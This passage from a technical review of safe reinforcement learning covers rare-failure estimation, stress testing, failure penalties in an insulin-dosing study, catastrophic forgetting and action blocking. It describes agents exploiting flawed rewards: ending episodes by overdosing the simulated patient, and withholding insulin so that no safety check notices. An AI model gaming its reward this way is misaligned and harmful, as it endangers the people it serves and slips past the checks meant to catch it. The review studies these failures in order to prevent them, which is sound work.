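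Arief and colleagues' solution is to overestimate the failure rate on purpose. They train a classifier to mark out a region that contains all the failures and possibly some safe situations, then estimate the probability of that region. This gives an upper bound on the failure rate, which is loose if the classifier is poor. The guarantee depends on the assumption that any situation more extreme than a failure is also a failure. This is reasonable for a car following another that brakes harder and harder, but isolated failures surrounded by safe situations would violate it.

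### Do weak and strong agents fail in the same situations?

The 2018 estimates came close to those from the long random tests, so the predictor can't have missed most of the failures in either task. But a factor of three is a loose standard, because an estimate that missed half of all failures would still meet it.

*Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023) provides independent evidence that failures from training can help find failures in finished agents. Biagiola and Tonella trained predictors on the training failures of three agents, which parked a car, controlled a walking humanoid and drove a car on a road. They then repeatedly altered a starting condition in whatever way most increased the predicted chance of failure. This found about 50% more failures, and more varied ones, than the sampling method of Uesato and colleagues, which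 also relies on training failures but picks whichever of many random candidates is most likely to fail, according to its predictor.

Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, mapped where failures occur in three simple control tasks. For each task, they trained agents with three algorithms and ran up to 100,000 tests per agent, spread evenly over the starting conditions. Many failures formed clusters, and within a task these clusters appeared in similar places whichever algorithm had trained the agent. This suggests that the task largely determines where the clusters are, which supports learning from related agents. Other failures were isolated points, away from the situations a person would expect to be hard.

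Their own search method, Prior Random Testing, is meant to find both. It needs no training data. The tester specifies which starting conditions look hardest, such as a pole that is already tilted and moving. The method prioritizes these but always places the next test in a large gap between earlier ones, so it eventually covers the whole range. The table compares it with random testing and with MDPFuzz, which uses low rewards as a guide to failure. Each figure is the average of 20 searches.

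| Task | Failures in 100,000 random tests | Random tests to first failure | Prior Random Testing | MDPFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart | 226 | 492 | 63 | 2,341 |
| Land a spacecraft | 164 | 533 | 70 | 616 |
| Drive a weak car up a hill | 56 | 2,177 | 444 | 96 |
| Keep a humanoid walking | 112 | 1,261 | 525 | 1,268 |

The reward did not help find failures in the pole task because every successful episode earned the same amount. In the hill task, episodes near the failures earned low rewards, and MDPFuzz was by far the best method. Prior Random Testing did worse there because the failures were some distance from where Lin and colleagues had expected them. The humanoid result is less certain. Given 112 failures in 100,000 tests, random testing should need about 890 tests on average to find one failure, so the true saving may be closer to 40% than to the 58% in the table.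 Lin and colleagues did not compare their method with predictors learned from training data.

Scattered failures are a problem for any predictor that relies on results from similar situations. In the pole task, a search method that repeatedly altered the failures it had already found missed another group of failures, and Lin and colleagues doubted that more tests would have helped. Spreading the tests evenly does find scattered failures, but it takes about as many tests as random testing.

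Data for predicting an agent's failures can come from simulators and other substitutes that are easier to test, as well as from weaker versions of the agent. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (Parashar, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses a limited number of full tests to decide how much to rely on the substitute. In one task, synthetic copies of road images substituted for the real ones. The correlation between the substitute's results and the predicted results of the full test was about 0.5 in the regions where failures occurred, and the method raised the share of failures that the predictor detected from 18% to 49%. In a planning task for self-driving cars, the substitute replayed recorded drives, while in the full test the planner's actions affected what happened next. The correlation in that task was only about 0.15, and the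 substitute added little.

### Controlling the whole episode

When failures depend on events during an episode, a simulator lets the tester choose those events as well. In adaptive stress testing, a second reinforcement learning agent acts as the tester. It adds disturbances at every step and earns more reward for causing a failure with disturbances that are likely in reality.

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) applied adaptive stress testing to commercial driving software for trucks. The software plans paths by optimisation and is not a learned policy. As another vehicle cut in front of the simulated truck, the tester added errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. Random errors caused no collisions in 2,000 episodes, which on its own would rule out only failure rates above 0.15%. After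 1,000 training episodes, adaptive stress testing caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 episodes.

The 94.6% measures how well the search works, not how often the truck would crash. The search also tended to find the same pattern of errors repeatedly, so the researchers tried a second method, which trains a generative model on the most dangerous 30% of its own samples, generates new ones and repeats. This method caused only nine collisions in 300 episodes, but the errors were more varied and more realistic. In four of the nine, no policy could have prevented the collision by braking at that point, because the truck could not physically brake hard enough. Testers need to exclude such cases before counting failures against a policy.

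*RoboFail* (Sagar and Senanayake, 2024) trains an agent to find changes that make robot policies fail, such as a different table colour. Its "failure probabilities" add up to 1 across the possible changes, even for a policy that almost never fails, so they rank the policy's weaknesses but don't measure its failure rate.

Subset simulation estimates the rate of a rare failure by multiplying the probabilities of reaching successively more severe levels. With insulin, the tester could first estimate how often glucose falls below 54 mg/dL, then how often those episodes go below 30, and then how often those go below 5. If each probability were one in ten, the failure rate would be one in 1,000, but the tester would never have to directly estimate a probability smaller than one in ten. To get enough episodes at each level, the tester makes small random changes to episodes that have already reached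 it. The method needs a graded score, which the lowest glucose level in an episode provides. Uesato and colleagues rejected the method because they recorded only whether an agent failed. Even with a graded score, the early levels could be misleading if most mild lows have a different cause from the fatal ones. In *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of industrial testing for self-driving cars, practitioners reported that they already use such techniques, and that the main difficulty is the large number of variables in a realistic scenario.

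Other methods search for failures and estimate their probability at the same time. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, update a predictor after each round of tests and use it for both. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) adds a bound, at a chosen confidence level, on how far an estimate from a finite number of tests may be from the true rate.

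Aviation engineers have used importance sampling and adaptive stress testing on systems that prevent collisions between aircraft. However, *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) cautions that these methods do not guarantee a system's performance, because they may not cover every scenario. *Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook on testing autonomous systems by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, therefore also covers formal methods, which calculate every state that a system could reach. Those calculations require a mathematical model of the system, whereas a tester can run episodes of a policy without knowing how it works.

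## Setting a penalty for failure in the reward

The reward in the insulin study is never positive, so a policy can get a higher total reward by killing the simulated patient quickly, which ends the episode.

### The incentive to end an episode early

At a typical risk score of 6.5, a ten-day episode of 2,880 readings has a total undiscounted reward of about −18,700. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying at that score forever gives a discounted return of −6.5 / (1 − 0.99), or −650. A policy that leaves glucose at 400 mg/dL, where the score is about 56, has a discounted return of about −5,600.

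Suppose a huge overdose makes glucose fall steadily from 140 to 5 mg/dL in 45 minutes. The penalties for the nine readings during the fall total about 1,000, which is more than the total for a lifetime of good control but much less than the total for staying at 400 mg/dL. With discounting, the incentive to end the episode is therefore strongest early in training, when the policy still controls glucose badly.

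Fox and colleagues removed the incentive to overdose by adding a termination penalty of 100,000 for letting glucose fall below 10 or rise above 1,000 mg/dL. The overdose now incurs a penalty of more than 90,000, which is worse than any way of keeping the patient alive. They also tried rewards based on time in the normal range and distance from a target. The risk score worked best because it penalises low glucose more heavily, which led to fewer lows.

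Discounting limits how far ahead the penalty has an effect. Each five-minute step multiplies a future reward by 0.99, so a failure four hours away counts as a loss of 61,700 and a failure one day away as 5,500. Two days are 576 steps, and

100,000 × 0.99⁵⁷⁶ ≈ 306.

A dose that raised the chance of a failure two days later by one percentage point would count as a loss of about 3, less than half the penalty for one ordinary reading. This matters little for a single overdose of fast-acting insulin, which does its harm within hours, but more for failures that build up over days.

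### What the penalty achieved

Fox and colleagues measured the effect of the penalty by training policies with and without it on six virtual patients. They picked two children, two adolescents and two adults, to include both ordinary and hard-to-control patients. The catastrophic failure rate was 4.2% without the penalty and 0.2% with it.

They do not say how many episodes they ran. If they used the same design as their main test, the rates correspond to about 76 and 4 failures in 1,800 episodes. Chance would not explain a gap this large unless nearly all the failures came from one or two bad runs.

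The comparison shows that a never-positive reward is dangerous without a penalty. It is weaker evidence of how well penalties prevent rare failures in general, because the policies without the penalty were trained on a reward that could favour ending the episode. A reward without that flaw would have been a harder test of the penalty. One of the six patients was the adolescent whose policies gave no insulin at all when trained from scratch with the penalty. An untreated patient is very unlikely to reach 5 mg/dL, so some of the improvement may have come from withholding treatment.

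### Adding a constant to every reward

When Fox and colleagues fine-tuned policies trained on another patient, they dropped the failure penalty and added 100 to every reward. The reward is then positive whenever glucose is between about 36 and 573 mg/dL, so a policy loses future reward if the episode ends early.

This is a termination penalty in another form. If an episode ends after T steps, a constant c added to every reward contributes

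c + cγ + … + cγᵀ⁻¹ = c/(1 − γ) − γᵀ × c/(1 − γ).

The first term on the right is the same for every policy, so it does not affect which policy is best. The second term is the amount that a penalty of c/(1 − γ) at step T would subtract. With c = 100 and γ = 0.99, that penalty is 10,000. The change therefore amounted to cutting the penalty to a tenth, as long as training does not treat reaching the time limit as the end of an episode.

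The researchers made the change because the large penalty caused returns to fluctuate during training. Without it, returns and policy updates were more consistent. They considered the extra safety unnecessary because fine-tuning started from policies that were already stable.

The results give some reason to doubt that. The transferred policies had no catastrophic failures before fine-tuning, but their failure rate was 0.5% after five rounds and 0.22% at the end. The policies trained from scratch with the full penalty ended at 0.07%. The smaller penalty may not be the cause, since the fine-tuned policies also started from different weights and trained for a sixth as many rounds. Fox and colleagues suggest that training on the individual patient may have made the dosing too aggressive.

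Designers can also combine a constant with a penalty. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* gives a positive reward of up to 51 per ten-minute step for glucose in the normal range and subtracts 10,000 if the episode ends early. The policy also loses the reward it could have received in the rest of the 48-hour episode. Before discounting, this loss is at most about 14,400 if the episode ends after one hour and about 300 if it ends with one hour left. The testbed in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* also ends episodes at critical glucose levels and applies a penalty when it does.

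If the reward is never positive, the penalty instead has to be largest at the start of the episode, because ending the episode then lets the policy avoid all the remaining negative rewards. A designer can scale the penalty with the remaining time, or fix it at the largest total negative reward that an early ending could avoid.

### The break-even rule

A penalty for failure has to at least remove any incentive to fail, but it also has to outweigh the extra reward a riskier policy earns in episodes without a failure.

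Let a bold policy have an average return G₁ before penalties and a failure rate p₁, and let a safer policy have G₂ and p₂. With a penalty K, their average returns are G₁ − Kp₁ and G₂ − Kp₂. The safer policy has the higher average if

K × (p₁ − p₂) > G₁ − G₂.

In other words, the penalty times the difference in failure probability must exceed the return given up for safety.

Suppose that a bold insulin policy fails in 0.22% of ten-day episodes and a cautious one in 0.07%, the two rates from the study. Suppose also that the bold policy keeps the average risk score 0.5 points lower. Over 2,880 readings it gains 1,440 points, so the penalty would have to exceed

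1,440 / 0.0015 = 960,000,

almost ten times the one that Fox and colleagues used. With their penalty of 100,000, the bold policy would come out ahead if it lowered the average score by only 0.053 points, less than 1% of a typical score. Discounting doesn't change this result if failure is equally likely at every step, because it shrinks both sides by the same factor.

A penalty loses influence as a policy improves because failures become rarer. At a failure rate of 4.2%, a penalty of 100,000 lowers the average return by 4,200 per episode, compared with about 18,700 from ordinary risk scores. At 0.22%, it lowers the average by 220, or little more than 1% of the total. Training can then raise the average return far more through small improvements in everyday control than by removing the last failures.

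### Why large penalties make training noisy

A larger penalty is the obvious remedy, but it makes returns more variable. In the earlier example, the risky policy earns 100 in every safe episode and the cautious policy always earns 98.5. The table shows the penalty at which their average returns are equal, and how much the risky policy's return varies at that penalty.

| Failure rate of the risky policy | Break-even penalty | Standard deviation of its return | Episodes needed for a standard error of 0.5 |
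|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,400 | 47 | 9,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 14,900 | 150 | 90,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 149,900 | 474 | 900,000 |

If the failure becomes ten times rarer, the penalty has to be about ten times larger, and estimating the average return equally well takes about ten times as many episodes. Each training update uses only a small batch of episodes. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, about 90% of batches of 100 episodes contain no failure, and the risky policy averages exactly 100 in those. In a batch with one failure, it averages 85. Most updates therefore push towards the risky policy, and an occasional very large one pushes away from it.

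Common ways to stabilise training can make this worse. The critic, the network that estimates future return, normally learns by minimising the squared error of its predictions. Fox and colleagues used the Huber loss instead because it improved convergence. This loss is proportional to the squared error for small errors but grows only linearly for large ones, so a single extreme outcome has limited influence.

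The Huber loss can make a critic underestimate the penalty for a rare failure. Suppose an action leads directly to a penalty of 100,000 once in 1,000 times and otherwise to no penalty. A critic trained on squared error would eventually learn the average penalty, which is 100. With the Huber loss and a threshold of 1 between small and large errors, the estimate that minimizes the loss is about 0.001. The effect in the insulin study was probably less extreme, because the critic learns each step's value from the next step's, and failure is nearly certain in the last steps before it happens. Still, a designer who raises the penalty should check that the loss function and any reward clipping don't cancel the increase.

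### When the mistake comes well before the failure

The break-even rule requires failure rates that nobody knows before training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) instead derives a sufficient penalty from the range of the rewards, the discount factor, and the time between an irreversible mistake and the failure that follows.

Their example is a car approaching a pedestrian too fast to stop. It has not hit anyone yet, but no action can prevent the collision. They call such a state irrecoverable and assume that failure follows within H steps whatever the agent does. For the car, H is the time it takes to brake to a standstill. In their formulation, a failed agent stays in the failed state and receives −C at every later step, which is equivalent to a single penalty of C/(1 − γ).

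The derivation compares the best possible outcome of a fatal mistake with the worst possible outcome of staying safe:

1. After a fatal mistake, the agent can at best earn the maximum reward r_max for H steps, followed by −C for ever. This is worth [r_max(1 − γᴴ) − Cγᴴ] / (1 − γ).
2. An agent that stays safe earns at least the minimum reward r_min for ever, which is worth r_min / (1 − γ).
3. The mistake is always the worse choice if the first value is below the second. Rearranging gives

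C > (r_max − r_min) / γᴴ − r_max.

With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and H = 10, C must exceed 0.106, which is equivalent to a single penalty of 10.6. With rewards between −1 and 0, the single penalty must exceed 110.6. The extra 100 offsets the incentive that negative rewards create to end the episode early. It equals 1/(1 − γ), the discounted sum of lowering every reward by 1. The constant bonus for staying upright in some standard robot tasks also shifts the rewards, which already builds some safety into them, so Thomas and colleagues removed it.

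The formula also applies to the insulin reward. For blood glucose between 10 and 1,000 mg/dL, the risk score ranges from zero (best) to about 402 (worst, at 10 mg/dL). A penalty of 40,200/γᴴ is therefore sufficient.

| Time from irreversible mistake to failure | Steps | Present value of a 100,000 penalty | Sufficient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 12 | 88,600 | 45,000 |
| 4 hours | 48 | 61,700 | 65,000 |
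| 12 hours | 144 | 23,500 | 171,000 |
| 1 day | 288 | 5,500 | 727,000 |
| 2 days | 576 | 306 | 13 million |

By this standard, the penalty of 100,000 is large enough for mistakes that lead to failure within about seven and a half hours. A smaller penalty would often be enough, because the bound covers the extreme case in which one policy controls glucose perfectly until the patient dies and the safe alternative leaves the patient at 10 mg/dL forever.

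The result also assumes that an action in a given state always has the same outcome. Meals and sensor noise violate that assumption in the insulin simulator, and for rare failures the difference is large. If a bad action leads to failure only with probability q, and a completely safe alternative exists, the same derivation gives

C > (r_max − r_min) / (qγᴴ) − r_max.

If an insulin dose kills the patient after four hours in one case out of 1,000, the sufficient penalty rises from 65,000 to 65 million. A penalty that large would make the noise described above far worse.

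Thomas and colleagues combine the penalty, C, with a learned model of the environment. The model predicts ten steps ahead from situations the agent has already met, so the policy can learn from predicted failures as well as real ones. The algorithm recalculates C during training from the lowest and highest rewards seen so far. On four simulated robots, with five training runs each, this method earned returns comparable to those of several methods without such a model, with far fewer safety violations during training. The violations were mostly falls, which are common when walking robots begin training, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method prevents very rare failures.

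A penalty can also start before the failure. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction* (Zhang and Guo, 2022) trains a classifier to estimate the probability that an action will lead to an unsafe state, and subtracts λ times that probability from the reward at every step. The penalty then grows as soon as the estimated risk rises, so it is discounted less than a penalty given only at the failure.

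Zhang and Guo derive a lower bound on λ from a similar comparison of the best unsafe episode with the worst safe one of the same length. The bound assumes that the predicted risk rises in a straight line from the start of the episode to the failure. For an episode of 100 steps that starts with no risk and counts as dangerous once the risk passes 50%, with γ = 0.99, λ must exceed about 5.3 times the range of the rewards. The assumption fits an overdose poorly, because an overdose raises the risk all at once. The bound also covers only situations that the classifier rates as dangerous. With λ at 5.3 times the reward range, an action with a true risk of 1 in 1,000 incurs a penalty of only 0.0053 times that range per step, even if the classifier rates it correctly. On simulated robots, Zhang and Guo report results comparable to those of Thomas, Luo and Ma's method, without needing a model of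 the environment.

### Letting the agent set the penalty

Choosing a penalty by hand usually takes trial and error. In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2024) look for the "Minmax penalty", the smallest penalty that makes the optimal policy also the safest one, whatever the task rewards. They illustrate the problem by calculating the optimal policy for a short chain of states at different penalties. If the penalty is too small, the optimal policy may be unsafe, and if it is too large, learning may take longer.

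Their analysis uses two properties of an environment. The diameter D is the longest time, on average, that a policy can take to end an episode. The controllability C (unrelated to the penalty C above) is the smallest difference in failure probability between two policies. They originally gave the penalty as

(R_max − R_min) × D / C,

where R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest task rewards. This is the break-even rule in the worst case. The most return that an agent could give up for safety is the full range of rewards at every step of the longest episode, and the least it could gain is the smallest difference in failure probability.

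For example, suppose there are only two routes to a goal. The short one takes 5 steps and has a 10% chance of ending in lava, while the long one takes 25 steps and has a 2% chance. If each step gives a reward of −1, the long route is better when 0.08 × K exceeds 20, so the penalty K must exceed 250. For task rewards between −1 and 0, the formula gives 25/0.08, or 312.5, which also covers a task where steps give 0 on the short route and −1 on the long one.

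The original theorem also stated that any smaller penalty makes the optimal policy unsafe, regardless of the task's rewards. This is false, because a penalty of 280 is enough to make the optimal policy safe in the example. If the safe route were also the shorter one, no penalty would be needed.

The definition of controllability has a more serious problem. Suppose the agent can also take a third route of 26 steps with the same 2% chance of failure. Two policies now fail equally often, so the smallest difference between policies is zero and the formula gives an infinite penalty, although a penalty of 250 is still enough for the original task. Almost every environment has such pairs of policies, for example two that differ only in how they waste time. Leaving out exact ties would help only a little, because if the third route had a failure rate of 2.01%, the formula would give a penalty of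 260,000. Policies that choose between routes at random can also have arbitrarily close failure rates.

In some environments, no finite penalty minimises the failure rate. Suppose a vehicle can choose any speed v between 0 and 1, receives a reward of v, and crashes with probability 0.01v². With a penalty K of at least 50, the best speed is 50/K and the crash rate is 25/K², which approaches zero as K grows but never reaches it. A penalty of 100 gives a crash rate of 0.25%. A penalty of 1,000 reduces it to 0.0025%, but the vehicle then moves at a twentieth of its top speed. Insulin doses are also continuous, so the designer of a dosing policy may face a similar trade-off and have to decide what failure rate is acceptable.

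The 2024 version gives lower and upper bounds on the Minmax penalty instead of an exact value. Nangue Tasse and colleagues also prove that estimating the penalty accurately is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known for all cases. Their practical algorithm estimates the lower bound from the agent's predictions of future return and updates the estimate during training.

In tests on a grid with lava, the agent learned the short route when its movements were reliable and the longer, safer one when they were noisy. In a simulated task where a robot has to reach a goal without touching hazards, the algorithm learned safer policies than constrained methods, which limit the expected cost, but earned less reward. Constrained methods are often run with a cost limit of 25, which allows some failures, but their agents still hit hazards often when the limit was zero. When touching a hazard no longer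 ended the episode, the algorithm's agent remained safer than the others but had difficulty earning reward. The constrained agents failed often in these tasks, so the results do not show how the algorithm would affect a policy that already fails only once in thousands of episodes.

The latest version, from *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026), is simpler. It tracks the lowest and highest future returns the agent has predicted from any state, and the penalty for an unsafe step is the difference between the two. It adds no settings to tune and works with any reinforcement learning algorithm. Nangue Tasse and colleagues report that agents learned safe policies in complex continuous control tasks.

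The break-even rule suggests that this penalty could sometimes be too small. For example, if state values range from 0 to 100, the penalty is 100. The policy that earns 100 in safe episodes and fails once in 1,000 would then average 99.8 and still beat the cautious policy's 98.5. The cautious policy scores higher only if the penalty exceeds 1,400.

The penalty can rise above 100, however, because the agent's estimates include the penalty itself. If failure is likely from some state with probability q, whatever the agent does, the value of that state falls to about −qK. The rule then sets K = 100 + qK, which gives

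K = 100 / (1 − q).

The penalty passes 1,400 once the agent has correctly estimated the value of a state with at least a 93% chance of failure. If failure is certain, the equation has no solution and the penalty keeps growing as long as the agent updates its estimates. An agent that rarely reaches states where failure is nearly certain during training may therefore keep a penalty that is too small to prevent rare failures.

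## Why agents keep failing despite a penalty, and blocking actions instead

Even a large enough penalty can lose its effect during training. Once an agent has learned to avoid a danger, it collects few new examples of that danger. The network's estimates then drift until the dangerous action looks acceptable, and the agent tries it again.

### How an agent forgets a danger

A neural network uses the same weights for all states, so training on common situations also shifts its estimates for rare ones. If the recent data contains no examples of the danger, nothing corrects the shift. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, where "catastrophic" refers to the loss of what the network had learned, not to physical harm. An agent that kept a separate value for every state in a table would not have this problem, because each value would stay the same until the agent returned to that state.

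How soon an agent forgets depends on how long the algorithm keeps old data. DQN and soft actor-critic store past steps in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it. When the buffer is full, new steps replace the oldest. PPO trains on a fresh batch of experience and then discards it. *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the two approaches on a sequence of simulated parking tasks, with five training runs each. PPO lost its earlier skills when the task changed, while soft actor-critic kept them as long as the buffer held enough samples of the old task.

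The same limit applies to the insulin study. Fox and colleagues used a buffer of one million steps, which holds about 174 training rounds of 20 simulated days. By the end of the 300 rounds, the buffer would have lost all data from the first 126. Those rounds included the most dangerous period, since every checkpoint from the first 50 had a failure rate above 17%.

The buffer never fills during the 50 rounds of fine-tuning, but a policy that is already safe adds few failures to it, so the network trains on few examples of overdoses. This may partly explain why the transferred policies began to fail during fine-tuning, but nobody has tested this.

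Wrong estimates can also be self-perpetuating. *Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (2026) describes a PPO agent that had wrong value estimates for places it rarely visited in a simple four-room grid. The agent changed its policy based on those estimates and stopped visiting those places, so it never gathered the data that would have corrected them.

### The Pong experiment

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tested whether a penalty alone could stop an agent from making a known mistake. In the video game Pong, they counted it as a catastrophe when the agent's paddle came close to the bottom of the screen. At first, a person blocked every such move while the agent learned. After that, the agent could make the move but received a penalty larger than the most it could earn in a whole game.

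The agent learned to avoid the bottom of the screen most of the time, but its catastrophe rate levelled off above zero. One possible explanation is that the algorithm, A3C, picked bad actions by chance, because it samples actions from probabilities set by the network. The other is that continued training made the network worse.

To separate these explanations, Saunders and colleagues counted how often an agent that still had a blocker attempted a catastrophe. They tested it with and without random action choice, and with and without further learning. To stop the learning, they set the learning rate to zero, which freezes the network's weights.

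| Choice of action | Learning rate | Attempted catastrophes per episode | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, using the network's probabilities | 0.0001 | 0.012 | 0.004 |
| Always the most probable action | 0.0001 | 0.079 | 0.017 |
| Random, using the network's probabilities | 0 | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| Always the most probable action | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Random choice accounts for some of the attempts, since the frozen agent still made 0.003 per episode, but learning has a larger effect. Removing the randomness while the agent kept learning led to more attempts, perhaps because a agent that doesn't choose randomly repeats a bad action every time until training corrects it.

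Freezing the weights helps only if the policy is safe when training stops. Even after the agent had mastered Pong, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and three in ten.

### Newer evidence on forgetting

The Pong agent used a small network from 2017, but forgetting also occurs in language models. To isolate it, Shen, Milani and colleagues (*Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, 2026) collected the successful answers that models had produced during reinforcement learning on logic, mathematics and coding problems. They then trained fresh copies of each model on those answers, either in their original order or shuffled.

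The copies trained in the original order forgot more in all six combinations of model and subject. In one coding test, the final success rate was 12.4 percentage points below the best rate reached on each problem, compared with 4.3 points for the copy trained in shuffled order. Both copies saw the same answers, so the order must have caused the difference. The set of problems never changed, which means an agent can forget even when its task stays the same.

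Mixing in earlier successes reduced the forgetting in all six cases. But remembering a danger is a slightly different problem, because a buffer of successes contains no examples of what to avoid.

In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) tested safety with a simulated robot arm that had to close a tap, push a button and close a drawer without tipping over a coffee mug, and then do all three tasks again. The rule about the mug never changed, but an agent trained with constrained policy optimisation broke it more often whenever the task changed, including when it returned to the button task. *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods* (2025) had already found that constrained policy optimisation forgot more than an algorithm designed to retain earlier skills.

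Coursey and colleagues' own method, Safe EWC, subtracts five times the safety cost from the reward. It also discourages changes to weights that mattered in earlier tasks, by adding

(λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

to the quantity that training minimises. Here θᵢ is a weight, θᵢ* is its value after an earlier task, Fᵢ estimates how much it mattered there, and λ sets the strength of the restraint.

Safe EWC avoided the jumps in safety violations, but it completed only 14% of its tasks, compared with 85% for constrained policy optimisation. With so few tasks completed, the arm may seldom have come near the mug. Another method in the comparison had the lowest safety cost but a success rate of 1%. Each method had five training runs and the results varied widely, so the comparison is better evidence that forgetting happens than of how to prevent it.

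Evidence is mixed on whether language models trained to behave safely stay safe after further training. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) describes how later training on harmless examples can weaken safe behaviour. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) found much less loss. Plaut trained four models to use simulated tools safely and then trained them to be more helpful, and 84% of the improvement in safety remained.

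Plaut suggests that safe and helpful behaviour may overlap in these tasks. The second stage of training probably helped too, because it penalised departures from the safety-trained model and used a fixed set of examples, so the data did not shift as the model changed. An agent that learns by trial and error has no such fixed data.

### Intrinsic fear

One remedy is to give the memory of danger to a separate network. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, added what they call a fear model to DQN. It estimates the probability that the agent is about to reach a catastrophe, and training works as follows:

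1. When a catastrophe happens, store the last few states before it in a danger buffer. The number of steps covered is the fear radius.
2. Store the earlier states of that episode, and states from safe episodes, in a safe buffer.
3. Train the fear model to tell the two apart, taking half of each batch from either buffer.
4. Subtract the fear model's output from the value that the DQN learns to predict.

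DQN estimates Q(s, a), the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. With intrinsic fear, the learning target for a step that earns reward r and leads to state s′ becomes

y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′),

where the maximum is over the next actions a′, F(s′) is the estimated probability of imminent catastrophe, and λ, the fear factor, sets the size of the penalty. (The paper's version leaves out the discount factor γ.) If s′ is itself a catastrophe, the target is r − λ.

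This is the same kind of penalty as Zhang and Guo's predicted-risk penalty. The danger buffer protects it against forgetting. Catastrophes are rare enough that every example can be kept, and half of each batch consists of examples of danger, however rarely the agent now encounters it.

Lipton and colleagues designed a simple game, Adventure Seeker, to show why this is needed. A player on a hill moves left or right and earns more the higher it stands, but falls off if it goes too far. A standard DQN agent soon learned to turn back before the edge. With more training, it lost this behavior and went right wherever it stood. The agents with a fear model all stopped falling within 14 attempts.

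The fear radius has to leave enough time to react. Five steps were enough on the hill. In the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, some agents with a radius of five kept failing because the fear model warned too late to save the pole, so Lipton and colleagues used a radius of 20. For insulin, which acts over hours, five steps would cover only 25 minutes. However, a radius that is too large would label many harmless states as dangerous.

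Results were less consistent on three Atari games, where losing a life counted as the catastrophe. In Asteroids, the agent with a fear model earned more reward and lost fewer lives than the standard agent. In Freeway, it learned to score, while the standard agent never did. In Seaquest, it earned more reward but lost lives about as often, so a fear penalty doesn't guarantee fewer catastrophes.

The researchers also tried a simpler remedy, showing the DQN its stored catastrophes more often, but it brought no improvement. They concluded that the agent needs to learn about the states leading up to a catastrophe as well as the catastrophe itself.

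### How much return the fear penalty can cost

A penalty near danger could make an agent too cautious. Lipton and colleagues proved a limit on the loss for rewards between 0 and 1 per step. Suppose the best policy without fear spends at most a fraction ε of its time in danger states, and the fear model gives a positive value only there. The argument has three steps:

1. The fear penalty lowers the average reward of that policy by at most λε.
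2. The policy that is best under the fear penalty must do at least as well, counting the penalty.
3. Removing the penalty can only raise its score, so its real average reward is at most λε below the best possible.

With the fear factor of 0.5 used for the Atari games and ε = 1%, the loss is at most 0.005 per step. The bound is useless for Adventure Seeker, which used a factor of 40, once ε reaches 2.5%, because the agent could then lose all its reward without exceeding the bound. The highest rewards in that game are next to the edge, so the assumption that a good policy stays away from danger needs checking.

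The result limits only the lost reward, not the failure rate, and it assumes that training finds the best policy. A second theorem shows that the extra loss from an imperfect fear model shrinks in proportion to 1/N as the number of training examples N grows. But the constant in the proof is 3,200, so for a classifier with a complexity (VC dimension) of 1,000, the bound on its error would fall below 100% only after more than 3.2 million examples. The proof also assumes that the examples resemble the states that the final policy visits, and a buffer of old failures may not resemble them.

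### The patient who never received insulin

A penalty can also make a policy too cautious. For example, the policies that Fox and colleagues trained from scratch for one virtual adolescent never gave insulin.

The cause was the upper threshold for the termination penalty, 1,000 mg/dL. Without insulin, the other 29 patients reached that limit within ten days, so the policy had to learn to give insulin. This adolescent stayed below 1,000 mg/dL without any, so the policy could avoid the penalty by doing nothing.

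Doing nothing was still costly, but far less so than an overdose. The risk score just below 1,000 mg/dL is about 191. Staying there forever would have a discounted cost of

191 / (1 − 0.99) = 19,100,

less than a fifth of the 100,000 penalty for one failure. Early in training, a policy doses almost at random. If its doses led to a failure within about 13 hours, never dosing was better even at the worst glucose level allowed. The policy quickly settled on giving nothing and stopped exploring, so it never found out that moderate doses would have earned more.

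None of the safety checks detected that the policy was leaving its patient untreated, because the patient's glucose stayed within the allowed range.

The problem largely disappeared when Fox and colleagues started from networks that had been trained on another patient and already gave reasonable doses. The share of time with high glucose fell from 97% to 39%. They credit this warm start, but the fine-tuned policies also had a different reward, so the comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed. Lowering the upper threshold might also have helped, if an untreated patient's glucose would have crossed it.

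### Blocking actions

If an agent may forget a danger at any time, it is safer to block the dangerous action before it takes effect. Saunders and colleagues did this in Pong and two other video games. For about four and a half hours, a person watched a slowed-down game, replaced each catastrophic action with a safe one, and gave the agent a penalty for the attempt. The researchers then trained an image classifier on these decisions, and it took over from the person for the rest of training, with the game running at normal speed.

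To avoid missing a catastrophe, they set the classifier to block an action even if it seemed only slightly likely to cause one. They then relaxed the setting only as far as the agent needed to learn the game.

| Game | Catastrophe | Result with blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Paddle near the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | Agent shoots its own barriers | None |
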